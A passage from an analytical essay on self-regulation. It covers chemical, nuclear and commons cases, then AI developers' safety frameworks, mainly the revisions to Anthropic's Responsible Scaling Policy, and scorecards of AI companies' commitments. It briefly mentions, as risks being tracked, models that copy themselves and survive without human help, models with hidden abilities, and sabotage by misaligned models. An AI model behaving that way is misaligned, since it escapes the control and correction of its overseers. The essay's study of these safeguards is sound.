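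The results for accidents are better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But firms with dangerous plants might be keener to join, so the researchers looked for something that encouraged firms to join without itself affecting safety. They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal rules would force it to cut anyway, since a firm with a high share could join at little extra cost. On this basis they estimated that the programme reduced members' accidents by 69%, from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants.

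That figure is probably too high. It implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. It is also statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. A simpler comparison of similar plants gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Even by the smaller estimate, membership reduced accidents, but the same two economists found that it did not reduce toxic pollution. They explain the difference by what each goal costs. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring the company no profit. If they are right, the code changed companies' conduct only where it drew attention to something already in their interest.

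Critics had long asked for outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, outside auditors had to certify every member. King later wrote, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise", in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

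The evidence since then is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and could detect no effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a moderate improvement, and Khanna and Vidovic worked on both papers, so the findings are not fully independent. A likely reason certification showed no effect is that auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its emissions, and a company can have an excellent system and still pollute heavily.

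The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. These figures do not include a comparison with non-members.

### Promises to a regulator

Some companies promise a regulator that they will police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used this policy and data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to examine which facilities kept such promises.

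Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep them. Self-policing therefore worked least well at the facilities that most needed to change, and Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace ordinary enforcement.

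The result about threats is a little surprising. A company that promises under threat may care less about the rule than one that volunteers, and may only want the regulator to go away. But regulators presumably threaten companies they already distrust, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for how those companies differ from the rest. The finding is therefore better evidence for steady inspection than against penalties.

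Customers can sometimes enforce standards in place of a regulator. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified under international management standards. The firms chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, and the sanctions they expected. A buyer could learn fairly little from a certificate alone. Customer pressure also depends on customers caring about the harm, which is less likely when it falls on strangers.

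### Nuclear operators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and collects performance data so managers can compare their plant with others. When it sees a large enough gap, it records an "area for improvement", as its chief executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. In E&E News's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a consultant says INPO's oversight "goes well beyond" what the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, does.

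Competitors do not usually submit to this sort of inspection. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities accepted it because they recognised that one utility's actions affect all the others. Public anger after another meltdown could close every plant in the country. Federal law also links the utilities financially. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of other large reactors must help pay, and NRC rules make them guarantee those payments in advance. In a blog post, Devanney argues that this means the plants insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

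INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, describe two occasions when INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and ordered one shutdown. Rees also noted that nuclear companies were few and faced limited competition, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

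In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By the time INPO's then head gave the speech reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, output had reached about 91% and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but these figures can't show how much, because no comparable group of American plants stayed outside INPO, the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience.

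INPO's reports on individual plants are confidential. Supporters argue that operators speak more frankly to one another if the public will not read the reports. The secrecy is less worrying because the NRC also keeps its own inspectors at every plant and requires operators to report certain events.

Several nuclear start-ups are balking at membership, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the E&E News article. One reason may be that very small reactors are exempt from the shared accident payments, although a young company may just want to avoid the expense of joining. Their decisions could show whether peer review survives when some companies no longer share the same risk.

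After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the White House commission investigating it considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chair said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

The best evidence that people can enforce rules on themselves comes from small communities that share a natural resource. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel Prize in economics, studied communities that had shared resources such as fisheries and pastures for generations without exhausting them. Many economists had once thought this was impossible unless a government or private owner took control. In 1990 Ostrom proposed eight principles that these communities' arrangements had in common.

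Two of her principles concern enforcement. The people who monitor the resource and its users are either users themselves or accountable to the users. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes sanctions as graduated, meaning that users, or officials accountable to them, impose penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Neighbours are more willing to impose a mild first penalty, but graduated sanctions must become heavier if the same person offends again.

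Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases. A case supported a design principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if it was absent and the community failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The original researchers had chosen the cases for many different reasons, and the coders relied on their judgements, so the review shows an association but does not measure the size of an effect.

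Randomised trials give firmer evidence on monitoring. Researchers helped communities in six countries monitor shared resources such as forests and water. On average, monitoring reduced people's use of the resource and made them better informed about its management and more satisfied with it, according to EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*.

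These communities differ from most institutions with ethical codes because their members suffer directly when others break the rules, as a fisherman does when his neighbour takes too many fish. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company suffers from another company's pollution mainly through damage to the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect with better publicity, without reducing pollution. Abused children and badly treated patients, much like people who live near a chemical plant, are outside the group that enforces the code.

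### Six conditions

Together with the cases from churches, medicine and universities, these studies suggest six conditions under which a self-applied standard is more likely to hold.

| Condition | Strength of evidence | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers its authors | Moderate | Case histories |
| It is specific enough for someone to show a breach | Moderate | Case histories, Responsible Care |
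| Evidence reaches outsiders without the issuer's consent | Fairly strong | Inspection data, monitoring trials, case histories |
| Someone outside can impose a cost | Strongest | Several comparative studies, INPO |
| Peers who can punish are themselves harmed by a breach | Mixed | INPO, shared natural resources |
| The issuer cannot rewrite the rule while it is under strain | Weak | Theory, case histories |

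No study has tested all six conditions together. INPO meets most of them and the original Responsible Care met few, but the two programmes also differ in the number of members, the strength of competition and the kind of harm they are meant to prevent, so comparing them cannot show which condition matters most. Standards sometimes hold even when a condition is missing.

The case for applying a code to an institution's own leaders rests more on logic than on data. An institution can hardly enforce a rule against people it exempts, but nobody seems to have compared similar institutions whose codes do and do not cover their leaders. The Dallas Charter gave the American bishops no way to discipline one of their own even after a court convicted him, whereas the University of Michigan's policy applied to its president. Covering leaders can also achieve very little. Medical codes have long applied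 to senior doctors, and that did not help the children at Bristol. Leaders can be forced out even when no code covers them, as Cardinal Law was in Boston when his own priests turned against him.

Specific rules help because they limit what an issuer can explain away. The Dallas Charter left bishops to decide what "credible" meant, while the American definition of research misconduct lets an outsider argue fairly precisely that a scientist falsified an image. But people can also see how to avoid a precise rule, as American hospitals can by suspending a doctor for exactly 30 days. INPO's reviewers can apply quite broad standards because they know what a well-run plant looks like. Self-applied standards probably depend on someone other than the issuer being able to tell when a breach has occurred, and a qualified reviewer may sometimes be more useful for this than a detailed text.

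Short and Toffel's results support the idea that independent access to evidence helps self-applied standards hold. So do the monitoring trials, although many of the monitors were members of the community. In the case histories, it took outsiders to reveal the accused priests still working in Philadelphia, British surgeons' death rates and the problems in Francesca Gino's data. Responsible Care is the main counterexample. Its members' emissions were public throughout the years King and Lenox studied, but they improved no faster than other firms. Publishing evidence seems to achieve little unless somebody has the expertise to interpret it and a reason to act.

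Institutions seem more likely to keep their own standards when outsiders can penalise them for failing, and more kinds of evidence support this condition than any other. Compliance was better where inspection was close, customers were demanding or the regulator was strong. Lillvis and McGrath found that American medical boards disciplined more doctors when the politicians above them favoured regulation. The Church of England opened its disciplinary hearings to the public because Parliament objected, and American universities follow detailed misconduct procedures because their research grants depend on it. Many of the communities Ostrom studied are an important exception because they punish offenders without outside help. The University of Michigan's regents also dismissed their president although no court or regulator required it. In both cases, the people who could punish had something to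 gain from doing so.

Peers' interests therefore matter, but shared harm can lead peers either to report a breach or to hide it. Every American bishop suffered from the scandal in Boston, and before 2002 the fear of such a scandal was a reason to keep quiet about a colleague. In the concealment model, peers who share the harm from a cover-up also share the harm from an admission. An operator who ignores a badly run reactor may face an accident that nobody can hide, while a bishop who ignored abuse could reasonably expect it to stay hidden for decades. Shared harm therefore seems most useful when a breach is likely to come to light even if nobody reports it. Doctors often lack even this incentive, because an incompetent surgeon harms his patients, and a colleague who reports him may lose referrals. A university department likewise benefits from a star researcher's grants, while much of the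 harm from his fraud falls on scientists elsewhere.

The evidence is weakest on whether rules hold better when they are harder to change. The American Psychological Association's interrogation guidelines are a clear warning about rewriting rules, and the theory of time inconsistency predicts the problem, but no comparative study has tested it. There are also good reasons to allow changes. Ostrom found that lasting communities let the people subject to a rule help revise it, and King lists a forum for making new rules among the features of effective industry programmes. The Church of England's rules became stricter under pressure, as did Responsible Care's. At Harvard, the interim policy that Gino complains about may have made enforcement easier. American medical boards are less of a test because they can be lenient without changing any rule. The condition is therefore most convincing in a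 narrower form, that people whom a rule is about to constrain cannot loosen it without someone else's consent.

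## What AI developers have promised, and how the promises have changed

Since 2023 AI developers have written safety rules for themselves, and several have since loosened some of them. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including these three, promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By early 2026, 12 companies had a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

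Anthropic's policy has the best documented history, with nine versions in less than three years.

### From test to safeguard

A framework's promises take effect when a model crosses a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it.

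The company then has to find out whether a model can do this, which is difficult. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high, because knowing biology is different from producing a weapon. To learn more, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

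In May 2025, without waiting for proof, the company activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, automated filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Under ASL-3, the company also restricts who can get around the filters, pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and makes it harder to steal the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy.

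This is a fairly encouraging example. The rule was specific enough to make Anthropic build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, and the company considers this one of the policy's successes. But Anthropic could add the safeguards at what it called reasonable cost and keep selling the model.

### Who decides, and what a careless rival changes

The three companies give the main decisions to their own executives or internal committees. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Some of these terms may have changed, because Google DeepMind has since revised its framework and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its own.

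| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils |
| Role of the board | Learns of decisions afterwards, but must approve some in advance | Can reverse a decision | None specified |
| If rivals are careless | Promises to delay may not apply | May lower safeguards on four conditions | May not adopt some safeguards |

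Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, receives reports of breaches and proposes amendments, and so has a role in nearly every step of enforcement. If an employee reports the officer, a board member must be among those who receive the report, but the policy has no similar requirement for reports about the chief executive.

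Anthropic's board shares its oversight with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Both must approve a risk assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger to a world that already contains other companies' models. This check is sensible because executives under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive.

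OpenAI's escape clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. For most of these conditions, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has complied. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful, because it prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards quietly.

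Google DeepMind's clause was shorter and looser. The company described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not promise to announce when it relied on the clause.

The clauses on rivals in Anthropic's current policy instead state when the company will do more. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must at least match their precautions.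 Under a third clause, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead, and its competitors are not all careful. The company says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover.

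### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic had already loosened its policy several times before the large revision of February 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), it had just missed the three-month deadline by three days. The company argued that rushing made the tests worse, which is plausible, but a three-day delay is a weak reason to double the interval. Under the same revision, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger more testing instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards.

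In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It activated ASL-3 eight days later. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level was many people getting past the filters. That may be correct, but the timing also fits an issuer loosening a rule just as it starts to bind.

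Anthropic also broadened its escape clause, according to Williams and Freund. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then also have to press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

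Other companies have loosened some commitments and tightened others. In April 2025 OpenAI added its clause on rivals and removed mass persuasion from the severe risks its framework tracks, leaving it to other company policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

In May 2025 Anthropic still called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage until it had adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

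The new version split the old promises into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second covers measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Several of the hardest safeguards moved to the second list, including security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model. This is roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

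Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining which risks from a misaligned model were most pressing and how it had reduced them. The new version had a single, higher threshold for automated research. The policy also no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the text.

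Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel for staff, and a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the company's decisions were right.

Most of version 3.0's additions are about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff can use, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. If the company thinks a model poses a significant risk, it must say so even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

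The reports give critics a lot of material to examine. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more than 60 pages long. It divides the case for safety into eight claims and lists ways they could be wrong, for example if models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. The company calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method that could get past the company's own weapons filters at least as well as hundreds of outside participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A dated goal is easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but the company can choose goals it expects to reach,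 and it faces only some embarrassment if it misses one.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic added that thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than expected, so reaching one did not persuade governments or rivals to act. It also said that the US government had shown little interest in regulating safety, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined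 the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length in a blog post and acknowledged that its biggest change was giving up the "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. According to Williams and Freund, another argument for the revision was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop.

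This is a serious argument, and it fits the concealment model. The old policy raised A, what a developer loses by admitting a problem. Version 3.0 lowers it, because Anthropic can now report a high risk and carry on. The public may learn more as a result, but an admission also does less to protect anyone. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what people outside the company do with the information, and the policy does not require them to act.

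The competition argument is harder to assess. It resembles the earlier example of companies that will each keep a safety rule if they expect their rivals to, and the promises to match careful rivals are a reasonable response. But Anthropic, which made the argument, also gained from it. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can show what would have happened if it had paused.

### A broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of letting people believe in a promise that it later withdrew. The company's best defence is that the escape clause made the promise conditional from the start. Williams and Freund accept this but add that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and did not correct it.

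Version 3.0 makes the defence harder to sustain. In explaining what had changed, Anthropic wrote that the old policy had committed it to keep its models' risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This describes the old promise as unconditional, but the footnote in the old policy contradicts that description.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before admitting that it required a pause, so it did not break the promise in the ordinary sense. But the company had already received some of the benefit. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He regards this as healthy, because rivals then copy the practice to compete for staff. But a safety promise can also attract people years before anyone finds out whether the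 company will keep it, a pattern described by Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency. Employees can leave if they feel misled, but by then they have helped to build the company.

Williams and Freund had mixed views of the revision. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting a high risk. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without disclosing anything more in return.

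They became more positive about Anthropic's retreat after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then lose its influence. It could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. The third option was to drop the promise and explain why. They preferred this because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment it would not follow. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, which was partly why its retreat worried them less than it worried others.

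That comparison leaves out some middle options, several of which Williams and Freund suggest. Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required the board's consent before deploying models above a certain level. It could also have kept the promise to pause but let an outside body waive it. Any of these would have at least partly dealt with the competition problem without leaving the company to grade, in their phrase, "its own homework".

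They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. The proposal partly answers the criticism, though it came nine months late.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic changed the policy four more times in the next five months.

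| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold more precisely, and states that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust demand an outside review and requires its approval of the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
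| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold, guarantees the full Risk Report to fewer staff, and requires the company to disclose that it has removed material from the public version | Mixed |

Version 3.3 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change makes a policy stricter. The earlier threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team with expert support to build a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The new threshold is stricter because it covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. But it is also looser, because significant help is no longer enough. The model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

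The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, so *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gave two ways to meet the threshold. Either the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress that would have occurred without it.

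Version 3.4 made the second test harder by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company saw before AI contributed much. Suppose AI systems used to improve ninefold a year, by some overall measure, but would now improve only threefold a year without AI's help. If AI's help keeps the rate at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because ninefold improvement would take two years at the slower rate. That would probably have met version 3.1's test. Version 3.4 would also require 81-fold improvement in a year, which would have taken two years at the old ninefold rate.

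Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and that progress may stay steady even if AI is responsible for much of it. This explanation makes sense, but it also means that AI could do most of the company's research without crossing this part of the threshold.

Even after the change, Anthropic soon met the threshold. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the relevant part of the August Risk Report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

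Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models. In an assessment published the day before, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true, but the duty to get an outside review depends on a particular model being "highly capable". On a literal reading, then, the company could declare the threshold met and still have no model that the duty applied to. METR had reviewed the August report anyway.

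At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. Amodei still considered a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He described the company's recent steps as voluntary, which leaves Anthropic free to reverse them, and said he hoped to formalise them over time. On 2 December, version 3.4 was still the latest on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

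### The four questions applied

The questions about who proposes a change, when, with what reasons and over whose veto give Anthropic's revisions an uneven result.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose every amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy. They also decide whether to go ahead with a model, so the people the policy most directly constrains write the text the board votes on. The American Psychological Association's 2005 task force had a similar weakness, but Anthropic, unlike the association, openly states who proposes its changes.

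Anthropic adopted version 3.0 before it reached the levels at which the old policy would have required the most expensive safeguards, which is better than waiting for a crisis. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, it had announced that its newest model did not cross the junior researcher threshold, while admitting that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Version 3.0 then abolished the threshold at a time when the company might soon have been unable to deny that a model had crossed it. The change may not have saved the company much work, because it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which covered some of the same ground as the affirmative case.

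Anthropic does best on publishing its reasons. It keeps old versions online, marks the differences for most revisions, and explained the largest one in detail on the day it took effect. Because it had set out its argument, outsiders could find the weak points within weeks. Few of the churches, universities or professional bodies described earlier were as open about changing their rules.

The power to block changes to the policy is the weakest part. The board must approve amendments, but it only has to consult the trust, and no regulator, customer or outside reviewer has a say. Version 3.2 gave the trust real authority over who reviews the company's reports. A veto over any amendment that loosens the policy would have been a small addition and would have addressed much of the criticism of version 3.0.

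### Vague promises

Most frameworks are too loosely written for an outsider to show that a company has broken them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%.

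Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified how capable a model would have to be for them to pause development. SaferAI also found that vague wording made it hard to judge whether companies were complying.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have decades of accident data, while nobody can calculate the chance that a new model will help someone cause a pandemic. The study also graded only the written frameworks, and a company with a poor framework may still behave well. But the study is useful evidence about whether a framework can bind the company that wrote it.

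In Version 3.0, which came after the study, the Roadmap's dated goals are more specific than anything they replaced. But on the most serious dangers, Anthropic replaced lists of required controls with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It acknowledged that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. Nuclear operators have enough experience to judge one another's plants by broad standards, but no one has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than any built so far.

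### Duties in the documents that shape models

AI developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, and some of these contain promises about the company's own conduct. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic promised to explain its reasoning to Claude, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust grows. Anthropic also described internal mechanisms meant to stop the company from training or using Claude in harmful ways, and told Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Since 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has included principles that the company says it will uphold itself, such as protecting people's privacy and being open about the important rules its models follow.

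Most of these are promises to try to do something, and the documents don't name anyone who could hold the company to them. Claude can object, but Anthropic trains it and decides what to do about its objections. The instruction to refuse is more unusual, because it is meant to make the company's own product a check on the company. That check would be weak if executives could quietly retrain the model.

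Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for, among other things, training that departs from the constitution. This would make it harder for employees to alter a model's values in secret, but the company's leaders would still control the records, the AI that searches them and the constitution itself.

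## Have AI developers kept their commitments?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed, for example, to have internal and external testers probe their models for dangerous abilities, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

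### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves whether 16 companies had kept the eight promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The promise to prioritise research on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

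The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Just one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. Secrecy is easiest to defend for weight security, because a company that explains how it detects disloyal employees helps those employees avoid detection. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that companies can usually disclose something without hurting themselves. The 17% score is therefore weak evidence about how well companies guard their models,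 but better evidence that the public could not tell how well they were guarded 17 months after the first companies signed.

The wording also required little of some signatories. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that never built one could sign in good faith and have almost no obligations. Other signatories barely develop models at all, and Apple had signed only five months before the search ended.

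The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They are also among the largest developers and have the most to publish, so their scores don't show that joining the forum improved their conduct. The study did not compare signatories with companies that had not signed, as the research on Responsible Care did for chemical plants.

### The Safety Index

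The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies more broadly, on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire.

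| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Most of these grades measure how safe a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its commitments, so a company can fail the Index without breaking a promise. But the Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The same four companies have also gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models.

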